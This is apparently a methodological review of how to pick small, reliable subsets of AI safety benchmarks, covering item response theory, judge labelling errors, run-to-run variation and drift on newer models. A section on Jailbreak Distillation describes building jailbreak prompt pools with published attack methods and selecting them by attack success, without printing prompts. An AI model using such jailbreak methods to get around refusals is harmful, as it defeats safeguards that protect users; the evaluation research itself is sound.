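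Separate subsets require more responses in total, because each one has to be long enough to rank models by itself. The evaluator also has to decide which behaviours count as separate. HarmBench's published categories are a reasonable place to start, since the versions of IRT that used them predicted responses better than those that inferred the abilities from the responses alone.

An evaluator who needs a single score can set proportional quotas for the behaviours, as in stratified sampling. In the example with models K and L, a 20-item test would have 15 direct requests and 5 copyright requests. Five copyright items preserve the mix but are too few to report a separate copyright rate, since the standard error for K would be more than 20 percentage points.

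Even with the right quotas, a subset can rank models in the wrong order if the items within each quota are chosen for how well they separate models. Suppose the chosen direct requests raise K's lead on direct requests from 10 points to 30, while the chosen copyright items leave L's lead at 40. K would then be ahead by 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 40 = 12.5 points, although the subset has the right mix and L is safer on the pool. To avoid this, the evaluator should first use each behaviour's score to estimate the rate on all the pool's items for that behaviour, and then weight these estimates by each behaviour's share of the pool.

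Quotas by difficulty don't solve the problem, because the direct requests alone may cover the whole range of difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues, who tested such quotas, acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait and suggest multidimensional IRT for future work.

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each ability. An adaptive test can then choose the item that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all of them, a rule called D-optimal selection. If each item measures only one ability and the abilities are treated as independent, the rule picks the item with the largest value of

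a²P(1 − P) / (information already collected about that ability)

Suppose the prior provides information of 1 about each of two abilities, one for direct requests and one for copyright. The test then gives four well-matched direct requests with a discrimination of 2. Each adds 1, which raises the information about direct requests to 5. A fifth such request would score 1/5 = 0.20, while a well-matched copyright item with a discrimination of only 1 would score 0.25/1 = 0.25, so the test switches to copyright.

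*On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) gives the theoretical reason for spreading items in this way. The usual selection rules optimize only the next item, but ability estimates converge on the true values only if the chosen items cover all the directions in which test-takers differ.

Evidence that this approach works in practice comes from capability testing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a company's data-analysis agent on a 519-question benchmark, calibrating its methods on 287 runs and testing them on 287 later ones. With 100 questions, the average error in the full score was 1.97 points for a multidimensional adaptive test, 2.92 for a one-dimensional one and 2.94 for random questions. But the one-dimensional test also gave every question the same discrimination, so the comparison doesn't show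 how much of the gain came from using several abilities. For everyday use, She and Lin chose a fixed subset spread over the range of difficulty because it was simpler to run. Its average error with 100 questions was 2.65 points.

Multidimensional IRT also has more parameters to estimate, which is a problem when there are only a few dozen models. How many more depends on whether the evaluator assigns items to abilities in advance. For HarmBench, a version with three preassigned abilities has only 162 more parameters than the one-dimensional two-parameter model, because each of the 81 models tested gets two extra abilities while each item keeps one difficulty and one discrimination. Letting every item depend on all three abilities instead raises the total from 1,039 to 2,631, and the log-loss was worse (0.284 compared with 0.258).

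### What a few items can cover

Even a method that balances a few broad behaviours can't cover hundreds of specific harms. The adaptive test ranked models on AIR-Bench 2024 with six items, which leave at least 308 of its 314 risk categories untested. Zeng and colleagues also group these into 45 broader categories, of which at least 39 would be untested. Because the test is adaptive, it may also test two models on different categories.

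Such a test can rank models overall but can't produce the detailed findings AIR-Bench was built to provide. For example, Zeng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked just behind the Claude 3 models overall, refused requests for medical advice more reliably than requests for legal advice. Within self-harm, models were less likely to refuse prompts about cutting than prompts about suicide or eating disorders.

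Even the full benchmark gives limited evidence about a single category. Each category has about 18 prompts, made from roughly six requests in three versions: the original, one in an uncommon dialect and one that claims the support of an authority. If a model passed 18 independent random prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 15%. These prompts aren't independent, so they give weaker evidence.

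Reporting on the 45 broader categories is more realistic. With 25 random items from each, the test would have 1,125 items, about a fifth of the pool. For a model with a safety rate of 90% in a category, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. The test would be far longer than a six-item test, but it could measure a model's safety on particular harms, which six items can't do.

Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which risks a benchmark covers and which it leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed explicitly specified the risks. Anyone who publishes a subset can easily do this by listing how many items come from each category, including the categories with none.

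### When one ranking is enough

Despite these problems, a single combined score can still give a rough ranking of models by overall safety, which Stewart and colleagues accept is enough for some purposes. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of AIR-Bench prompts and DBRX Instruct refused 15%. With a gap that large, almost any reasonable mix of items would put the two models in the same order.

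The correlations from HarmBench also support using one score for this purpose. If we treat the full score as a weighted average of the three abilities, with half the weight on standard requests and a quarter each on contextual and copyright requests, a perfect measurement of the standard ability alone would have a correlation of 0.93 with the full score. An evaluator who wants only a rough HarmBench ranking could therefore leave out the contextual and copyright requests, which make up half of the benchmark.

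The same calculation shows why a high overall rank agreement doesn't prove that a subset covers every behaviour. A subset of only standard requests could exceed Spagliardi and colleagues' target of 0.90, yet its correlation with the copyright ability would be at most about 0.45. The evaluator can detect this by calculating the held-out models' rank agreement separately for each behaviour.

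## Wrong safety labels and run-to-run variation

Comparing a subset with the full benchmark can reveal that the subset misses a behaviour, but not that the judge makes a consistent mistake, because the same judge scores both. Judge errors also affect which items get into the subset, because an evaluator who looks for items that separate the models will also find items on which the models behave alike and only the labels differ.

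### How judge errors change the gap between two models

A judge can raise a false alarm by labelling a safe response unsafe, or miss an unsafe response by labelling it safe. Let f be the share of safe responses that get a false alarm and g the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses. A model with a true safety rate of r then has a measured rate of

r(1 − f) + (1 − r)g = g + r(1 − f − g)

If 5% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe responses are mislabeled, a model with a true rate of r gets a measured rate of 0.05 + 0.9r, so the gap between any two models shrinks to 90% of its true size. For example, models with true rates of 92% and 88% get measured rates of 87.8% and 84.2%.

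The false disagreements increase the number of items needed more than the smaller gap does. In the earlier example, the two models truly disagreed on 8% of items. If the judge's errors on their responses are independent, the labels disagree on 16% of items, and more than half of those disagreements are false. Detecting the gap with 80% power then takes about 960 shared items instead of 385. The increase is smaller if the judge makes the same mistake on both models' responses to an item, because those errors cancel.

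The models keep their order on average as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. But if the judge wrongly flags 10% of the safer model's safe responses, perhaps because that model discusses the danger at length, and 5% of the other's, the order reverses. The safer model's measured safety rate is then 83.2% and the other's is 84.2%, and a longer test would make this wrong result look more certain.

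### Measured error rates

Several recent studies compare an automatic judge with human labels. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) does so for assistants that remember earlier conversations, and *SARSteer* (2025) for models that accept speech. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, both as shares of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) counts a separate decision for each combination of response and harm category.

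| Source | False alarms | Misses | Share of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (5%) | 4 of 83 (5%) | 91% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (17%) | 2 of 177 (1%) | 82% |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) | 85% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% | 73% |
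| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 233 of 4,854 (5%) | 76 of 146 (52%) | 43% |

An error rate of 5% each way is therefore realistic but optimistic. The rate depends heavily on the judge. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judges on conversations with AI companions, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%.

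The same judge produced the two rows for assistants with and without memory, so error rates can depend on what is being tested. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, some small models answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

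Judges sometimes give no label. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the safety filter of one judge, Fanar, mostly blocked it from judging the bad responses. Dropping unlabelled responses can make a model look safer than it is. If 90 of 100 responses are safe and the judge leaves half of the unsafe ones unlabelled, the measured safety rate rises from 90% to about 95%.

### Why selection can make label errors worse

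Models can appear to disagree on an item for three reasons. The item may be informative, with safer models refusing and others complying. It may be ambiguous, so that reasonable people would label the same response differently. Or the judge may have mislabelled some responses. Selecting items by entropy favours all three kinds, because entropy depends only on the share of responses labelled safe.

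Even rare labeling errors make a filter that removes unanimous items unreliable. If 20 models all respond safely to an item and each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one label is wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The models then appear to disagree, so the filter keeps the item. With the 82 models tested on AIR-Bench, the probability is 98.5%.

Most items of this kind would have only one or two wrong labels, so they would rank low on entropy. Items that confuse the judge are a bigger problem. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 143 of the 233 false alarms were reactions to alarming words, and 63 of the 76 misses involved harmful content presented as education. A prompt that invites either kind of response can get wrong labels for many models at once.

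Suppose a saturated benchmark has 1,000 items and 20 calibration models. On each of 100 items, three models fail. Another 40 items confuse the judge: every model responds safely, but the judge labels each response safe or unsafe at random, with equal probability. The judge labels everything else correctly, and all the models pass the remaining 860 items. The 100 informative items each have an entropy of 0.61, and nearly all of the 40 confusing items score higher. The top 40 items by entropy will almost certainly all be confusing ones, although these make up 4% of the pool.

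If the chosen items separate models only by chance, their scores won't reproduce the full ranking on held-out models. Testing on held-out models won't reveal label errors that consistently favour one model's style, because those errors affect the full score too. An evaluator can check for such errors by choosing items with one judge's labels and ranking the held-out models on the full pool with another judge's labels.

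Item response theory gives some protection against wrong labels, because an item whose labels are unrelated to the models' overall safety should get a low discrimination. The protection is weak when there are few models. With 19 calibration models, as on SafetyBench, about 15 in every 1,000 items with random labels will correlate above 0.5 with the models' overall scores by chance.

### Turning graded scores into safe or unsafe

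HELM Safety's two judges each rate a response on a five-point scale. To build a binary response matrix, an evaluator has to choose a cutoff for their average. Here are some invented ratings, with the average rescaled so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 the worst:

| Ratings | Average | Cutoff 1 | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 5 and 4 | 0.875 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
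| 5 and 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 3 and 3 | 0.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

Stewart and colleagues use a cutoff of 1, so one point off from one judge counts the same as complete failure. The average is also the same whether two judges contradict each other (5 and 1) or agree that a response is mediocre (3 and 3). An evaluator who keeps the separate ratings can send the contradictory cases to a person.

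A strict cutoff trades misses for false alarms. Suppose each judge independently mislabels 5% of responses:

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Chance of false disagreement among 20 safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| Safe only if both judges agree | 9.75% | 0.25% | 87% |
| Safe if either judge says so | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Majority of three judges | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14% |

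The strict rule suits an evaluator who wants to catch every unsafe response, but it works poorly for choosing items from a saturated benchmark, where nearly every response is safe and so most labelling errors are false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% would account for most of the recorded failures on the three HELM Safety datasets that Stewart and colleagues found too saturated to analyse.

Cutoffs also make labels unstable when many scores lie close to them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models more than once. On Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier labels the responses, a typical model's labels changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the label depends on a cutoff for similarity to reference answers, they changed on 25%. This instability may be another reason their short truthfulness test ranked models less accurately than the other two.

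A graded version of IRT avoids the cutoff, and Spagliardi and colleagues suggest it for future work. Stewart and colleagues decided against it because it has more parameters to estimate from the same few models. A simpler check is to rebuild the matrix with a second cutoff and keep only the items that separate the models under both cutoffs. This requires no new responses.

### Rankings under different judges

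Two judges can disagree on many responses and still rank models almost identically. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, two judges labelled the same 15,822 responses. Their level of agreement implies that they labelled about 11% of responses differently, but their model rankings had a correlation of 0.98. With so many responses, much of the disagreement averages out. In a 25-item subset, 11% is nearly three items, which is too few to average out reliably.

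Models with similar scores are more likely to change places in a ranking. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that act in the physical world, scored five models with three judges. Changing the judge moved no score by more than 1.5 points, but three models within 1.9 points of each other changed order under one judge.

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label six models' responses to HarmBench using twelve versions of the judging prompt. The share of responses labelled harmful varied by up to 24 percentage points. Kendall's correlation between the model rankings averaged 0.89, so on average slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between prompts. The share varied most for copyright items, by up to 40 points,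 and didn't change for harassment items. A method that favours disputed items could therefore choose different HarmBench subsets depending on the judging prompt.

Rewriting the instructions is also an unreliable way to correct a judge, because a judge may react to irrelevant changes in wording and ignore changes in the definition of safety. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording a safety policy moved 2.9% to 7.4% of items across the pass mark. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own tendencies.

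Different judges tend to be unstable on different items. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, of the items that flipped for at least one of two judges, fewer than 20% flipped for both. A second judge can therefore help identify items whose labels depend on the first judge's quirks.

### More items or more responses per item

A model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that classifying prompts from a single response mislabels 7.6% of them. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Processing requests together can still slightly change how a calculation is rounded, which can change one token and then everything after it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when the same requests were repeated without random sampling. The safety label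 flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, although the flips nearly cancelled out in the averages.

To see whether repeating items is worthwhile, let p be a model's chance of responding safely to a particular item. Let B be the variance of p across items and W the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same item. The two add up to r(1 − r). With n random items and k responses to each, the variance of the measured safety rate is

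(B + W/k) / n

A fixed budget of T responses allows n = T/k items, so the variance becomes (kB + W)/T. This is smallest when k = 1. Suppose r is 90% and labels flip between runs 4% of the time, so that W is 0.02 and B is 0.07. A budget of 300 responses gives:

| Items | Responses per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 3 | 2.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 4.9 points |

New items are a better use of the budget than repeated ones until the pool runs out. After that, only repeating items makes the measured rate more precise. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three responses per prompt, but it aims to classify each prompt correctly. An evaluator who only wants the average can accept errors on single prompts.

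A chosen subset is different because its length is fixed and the remaining items in the pool may be much less informative. Its items are also likely to be borderline. If W is 0.10 on 25 chosen items, chance variation between runs gives the score a standard error of 6.3 points. Collecting four responses per item halves the standard error to 3.2 points.

Repeated responses also help in choosing items. The evaluator can collect two responses per model for each shortlisted item and correlate the labels from the two runs across models. The correlation should be strong if the item measures a stable difference between models, and near zero if every model has an even chance of complying. With 60 models, the correlation in the second case would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. This check recovers what DISCO loses when it has only binary labels, but it can't detect mistakes that the judge repeats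 on both runs.

### Finding faulty items

Response patterns can also show which items a person should inspect. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about the model, all items must measure one ability, and models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. An item violates this expectation if its average correlation with the others is negative, or if models with high total scores fail it more often than models with low ones.

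They tested three statistics of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and all three statistics found these faster than a method based on how much the models' answers varied. Disagreement between models is therefore a poor way to find faulty questions on its own, and it is also an imperfect way to find informative ones.

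Truong and colleagues then gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. The experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of a benchmark's 50 questions. For AIR-Bench, one of the nine, the reviewer was one of its original authors. One faulty AIR-Bench prompt asks for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman, who runs a technology company. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

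The method became more accurate with more models and developers. The paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. The 29 models available for SafetyBench and WMDP are well below that range.

In a pool that mixes harmful and harmless requests, the harmless items can have negative correlations even if every label is right. Deleting them automatically would remove the check on excessive refusal. The evaluator should therefore calculate the correlations within each behaviour and treat a negative value as a reason to review the item, not proof that it is faulty.

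The evaluator should also calculate discriminations directly from the response matrix. Both Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use priors that force every discrimination to be positive, so neither fit can show that an item ranks models backwards. Very high discriminations are also worth checking. Katupputhur Ramprasath recommends reviewing items with a discrimination below 0.5, but he also found a few above 100 that dominated the information in his tests. One wrong label on such an item could noticeably change a model's estimated ability.

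### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Human review guided by item statistics has the most direct support, although Truong and colleagues didn't test whether removing faulty items makes small safety subsets more accurate. They do cite a case in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second-highest after earlier reviewers revised GSM8K.

A language model can do part of the review. Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to check the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the questions it flagged were invalid. Most of the faults were automatic grading mistakes, such as rejecting "15.0" when the answer was "15". Judging whether a response is harmful is harder, so this precision may not carry over to safety items.

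Using several judges helps less than the majority-of-three calculation suggests, because real judges make some of the same mistakes. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, people found 45 harmful and automatic judges flagged 352. So at most 13% of the flagged responses were harmful, and precision stayed low even with majority voting.

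A small subset makes human labelling practical. Labelling 25 items for all 77 models in the HarmBench matrix means reading 1,925 responses instead of 30,800, and each later model adds only 25. Human labels aren't perfect either. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69 between two safety experts, where 1 is complete agreement. Borderline responses therefore need a third reader or a clearer rule.

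## Whether a subset still works on newer and safer models

Choosing a subset saves effort overall when an evaluator reuses it on later models, but those models may behave differently from the calibration models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that fitted difficulties and discriminations are specific to a particular group of models rather than intrinsic to the items.

### How a subset loses its information

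Suppose a subset has 25 items, all with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, which suits an average calibration model. This is how precisely it would measure safer models:

| Ability of the model | Expected failures | Standard error of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 2.0 |

A model with an ability of 3 will almost always pass all 25 items, so the test can't separate it from other very safe models.

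The rule that removes unanimous items drops any item that every calibration model fails, even though such an item may be one of the best for separating later models once some of them start to pass it. Evaluators should therefore keep these items in reserve, after checking that the judge labelled them correctly.

Newer models aren't always safer. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues estimated the abilities of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, where higher ability means safer. Ability rose from 0.79 in the March 2023 version to 0.99 in the June version, then fell to 0.02 in the November version and −0.63 in version 0125. The paper dates version 0125 to January 2023, but OpenAI released it in January 2024. A subset for tracking a model over time therefore needs easy items as well as hard ones.

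### Choosing on older models and testing on newer ones

The direct test is to choose items using models released before some date, then compare the subset with the full pool on models released afterwards. Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both split their models at random, so their results don't show how well their subsets would have worked on the next generation. The best evidence comes from capability benchmarks.

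Rubinstein and colleagues repeated their older-to-newer test of DISCO on MMLU five times, each time drawing 346 of 385 older models for calibration and 36 of 40 newer ones for testing. They included tinyBenchmarks, which can choose questions by clustering either their IRT parameters or the models' past responses:

| Choice of questions | Estimate of the full score | Average error | Rank agreement |
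|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Share correct | 2.85 points | 0.933 |
| Random | IRT correction | 2.42 points | 0.936 |
| Clusters of IRT parameters | IRT correction | 3.13 points | 0.902 |
| Clusters of past responses | IRT correction | 1.93 points | 0.929 |
| DISCO | Random forest | 1.25 points | 0.980 |

Questions chosen by IRT did slightly worse on newer models than random questions scored the same way. That difference could be due to chance, since rank agreement varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. DISCO has a clearer lead, but it again relied on hundreds of calibration models. All five runs used the same cutoff date, so they test only one shift from an older generation of models to a newer one.

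Bean and colleagues held out the 95 most recent of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six capability benchmarks. The error of their item response theory (IRT) baseline rose from 3.9 to 6.3 points as the subset grew, which they attribute to overfitting. When they calibrated the baseline on models based on Meta's Llama and tested it on others, the error was 1.6 points with 2% of the items. The two tests use different models, but they suggest that a new generation of models can be harder to predict than a new model family.

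A general rise in scores can make a subset look better than it is. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which is about choosing whole benchmarks, reports that one method's lead disappeared in a test on later models when the errors were compared with the spread around the new models' own average instead of the old models' average. Suppose new models score 10 points higher than old ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Predicting the new average for every model would explain 96% of the variance around the old average but none of the variance among the new models. An evaluator should therefore report rank agreement among the new models.

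Bowyer and colleagues limit their claims for fixed subsets to models similar to the calibration models, and treat predicting stronger models' performance from weaker models' as a separate problem. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) proposes choosing a different subset for each new model, using the earlier models whose responses most resemble its own. This may reduce error, but the models' raw safety rates are no longer directly comparable because they come from different items.

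### What separates models on a saturated benchmark

Saturation also depends on which models are tested. Stewart and colleagues set aside three HELM Safety datasets as saturated, with mean pass rates of 92% to 94%, but note that these datasets may still measure weaker models well. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 19 of 77 models have safety rates of at least 95% on HarmBench, but no model exceeds 95% on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or WMDP.

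The 67 models above 95% on Anthropic Red Team range widely in ability, from 1.19 to 6.06, but this spread is based on very few failures, since each model failed fewer than 50 of the 1,000 items. When the models are ranked by safety rate, neighbours therefore differ by less than one failure on average. A difference of fewer than six failures is never significant at the 5% level under the sign test, so many of these models can't be reliably ordered by any scoring method.

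The size of the gaps depends on the prior as well as on the ability scale. Here are the abilities that four models would get if all 1,000 items had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, with and without the standard normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues use:

| Failures in 1,000 items | Ability without the prior | Ability with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 4.63 |
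| 1 | 6.91 | 5.09 |
| 0 | infinite | 5.25 |

A model with 43 failures and a model with one are 3.8 units apart without the prior and 2.1 units apart with it. Spagliardi and colleagues report a gap of nearly five units between models with the same two safety rates, 95.7% and 99.9%. Their items vary in difficulty and discrimination, which must account for the larger gap.

The fitted abilities also contradict that prior. If abilities followed it, only about nine of the 77 models would be above 1.19, but at least 67 are. This is probably because the fit also assumes that item difficulties are centred on 0. The models pass nearly every item, so the fit has to either lower the difficulties of 1,000 items or raise the abilities of 77 models, and raising the abilities moves far fewer values away from 0.

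In adaptive tests, the prior pulls each new model's estimate towards 0, which is well below the ability of almost every model in the group. In a short test, very safe models will therefore get estimates that are too low and too close together. Centring the prior on the calibration models' average ability would reduce the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the differences on Anthropic Red Team are real. With 51 adaptive items, the average rank agreement on ten held-out models was 0.91, and most of those models must have been among the 67. But when a model has only a few failures, the overlap between the 51 items and the full benchmark can produce much of that agreement. A better check would use only the models above 95% and test whether abilities estimated from half of the items predict failures on the other half.

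Separating very safe models ultimately requires harder items. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, add such items when needed. They first run a bank of items 40 times on each of nine reference models and keep an item if at least one reference model passes it 20% to 80% of the time. If a new model's ability is outside the range that the reference models cover, a program searches for items that the new model passes about half the time. They then run the reference models on these items too, to place the items on the existing difficulty scale.

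A new item's difficulty is hard to estimate if the new model is much safer than all the reference models. If the item's difficulty is three units above the ability of the best reference model, that model will pass it in only about two of 40 runs, and the others even less often. The estimated difficulty would then have a standard error of about 0.7. Adding one or two newer models to the reference group would fix this.

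### Renewing the prompts with Jailbreak Distillation

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built safety benchmarks that developers can regenerate as models improve. They started from HarmBench's 200 direct requests and used published attack methods on four small development models to create a large pool of prompts. They then selected 500 prompts from the pool and tested them on models they had not used in the selection.

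They compared four selection rules:

- Random selection ignores how the development models responded.
- RankBySuccess counts how many of the four development models each prompt defeats and keeps the prompts with the highest counts, breaking ties at random.
- BestPerGoal goes through the 200 original requests in turn and takes the most successful unused prompt for each, repeating until it has 500.
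- CombinedSelection takes the most successful prompt for each request, then fills the other 300 places by overall success.

The main results come from ten held-out models, which form 45 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two success rates didn't overlap, a stricter criterion than the paired test described earlier.

| Rule | Average attack success rate | Pairs separated | Original requests covered |
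|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

HarmBench's own prompts had an average success rate of 18.4%, so the new pool made the test much harder even before selection. RankBySuccess made it harder still but separated fewer models than random selection, because it ranks highest the prompts that all four development models fail. Selecting by entropy would remove those prompts. In a second experiment, with prompts that span several turns of conversation, CombinedSelection separated 36 pairs of models and random selection separated 31, so selecting for success doesn't always reduce separation.

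The best rule depends on what the evaluator expects from future models. A test that most current models fail leaves room for safer models to score better, but it may separate the current models poorly. For example, with RankBySuccess, the attack success rate was 97.4% for Gemma 3 12B and 93.8% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether different versions of the benchmark rank models alike. They compared each version with the original RankBySuccess benchmark:

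| Change to the benchmark | Kendall correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 0.956 | 1 of 45 |
| No Llama development models | 0.867 | 3 of 45 |
| No Gemma development model | 0.911 | 2 of 45 |
| No OLMo development model | 0.911 | 2 of 45 |
| New selection without any of the original prompts | 0.822 | 4 of 45 |

Removing a family from the development models changed the success rates of its held-out relatives by at most 1.6 points, so Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias for or against familiar families. The version with no original prompts, which is the closest to a real renewal, kept 41 of 45 model pairs in order. But these correlations are between versions of the benchmark, so they don't show how well any version reproduces the ranking on a full pool. The held-out models include newer versions of the development models, but the study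 dates from 2025 and doesn't cover the current generation.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Truong and colleagues predict a new item's difficulty from its text to avoid calibrating every item on many models. They use a small Llama model to convert each question into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, then fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the embedding. Across 22 datasets, including AIR-Bench, the predicted difficulties explained models' responses about as well as difficulties estimated by the usual calibration.

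They also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. It writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average gap between the target and the formula's prediction was 0.15 or less, but this doesn't measure how difficult the questions actually were for models.

A stronger check used 2,000 generated AIR-Bench questions and 35 models. Truong and colleagues fitted the original and generated questions together using 27 of the models, which put all the difficulties on one scale. For those 27 models, ability estimates from the original questions correlated at 0.96 with estimates from both sets combined, partly because both estimates use the original questions. For the eight held-out models, estimates from the original questions correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the generated questions alone. With so few models, the 95%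 confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

Their formula predicts difficulty but not discrimination, so it can find items of suitable difficulty but can't show which of them separate models sharply. It is also fitted to past models' responses. If a new generation of models refuses some kind of request more reliably, the formula will overestimate the difficulty of those items until someone refits it.

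Scales++, a method by Bean and colleagues, selects items without using earlier models' responses. They object that existing methods depend on future models failing in the same ways as past ones. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Scales++ then groups items with similar ratings and picks one from each group. A faster version, which replaces GPT-4o with a small neural network, rated all 28,659 leaderboard items in under 20 minutes.

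Bean and colleagues report that Scales++ predicted the scores of the 95 newest models from 143 items with an average error of 2.9 points, 63% less than random sampling. This implies that random sampling had an error of about 7.8 points, which is implausibly high. They define the full score as an average over items, and a proportion estimated from 143 random items has a standard error of at most 4.2 points, so the average error should be no more than about 3.3 points. Their random baseline seems to contain some other error, and Scales++ may have only a small advantage over a correct baseline.

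The method is also untested on refusals. A model's refusals depend largely on how its developer trained it, and ratings of reasoning and knowledge may predict them poorly. On TruthfulQA, the one benchmark in the collection that also appears in safety research, the average error was 8.7 points with Scales++ and 6.7 with IRT, but both figures come from small samples. The savings would also be smaller, because Bean and colleagues compare 16 ratings per item with responses from about 300 models, while the safety matrices of Spagliardi and colleagues needed only 29 to 82 responses per item.

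Predicted difficulty is therefore more useful for choosing which new items to try than for scoring models. An evaluator can use it to shortlist items, then run them on a few models before adding them to the test.

### Keeping scores comparable between versions

Replacing some of the items may change a model's score even if its behaviour stays the same. If the old and new versions of the test share some items, called anchors, an evaluator can use them to put scores from both versions on one scale. Even IRT scores need this step, because each fit has its own zero point.

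Suppose an evaluator calibrates the second version on newer models that are one unit safer on average. If each fit sets its own models' average ability to 0, every shared item will appear one unit easier in the second fit. Item E also leaked, and the newer models trained on it:

| Anchor | Difficulty in the first fit | Difficulty in the second fit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
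| B | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| E | 1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |

To convert abilities from the second fit to the first scale, the evaluator should add 1.0. The average change, including item E, is −1.6, so an evaluator who used it would overstate every newer model's ability by 0.6. The median change is −1.0 and gives the right answer. (When discriminations vary, the conversion also has to stretch or shrink the scale.)

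*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for a test that changes repeatedly. The procedure gives more weight to anchors with more responses and drops those whose estimates haven't settled. It also repeats the conversion for many plausible sets of item parameters, so the final ability estimates include the uncertainty in the conversion. But a leaked anchor can have a very stable estimate, so evaluators should also look for items whose difficulty changed much more than the others'.

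A small subset has little room for anchors. If each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.5 in both fits, the change in one item's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.7. The conversion then has a standard error of 0.32 with five anchors and 0.16 with 20, but 20 anchors would take up most of a 25-item test. If the pool mixes behaviours, the anchors also have to cover each behaviour.

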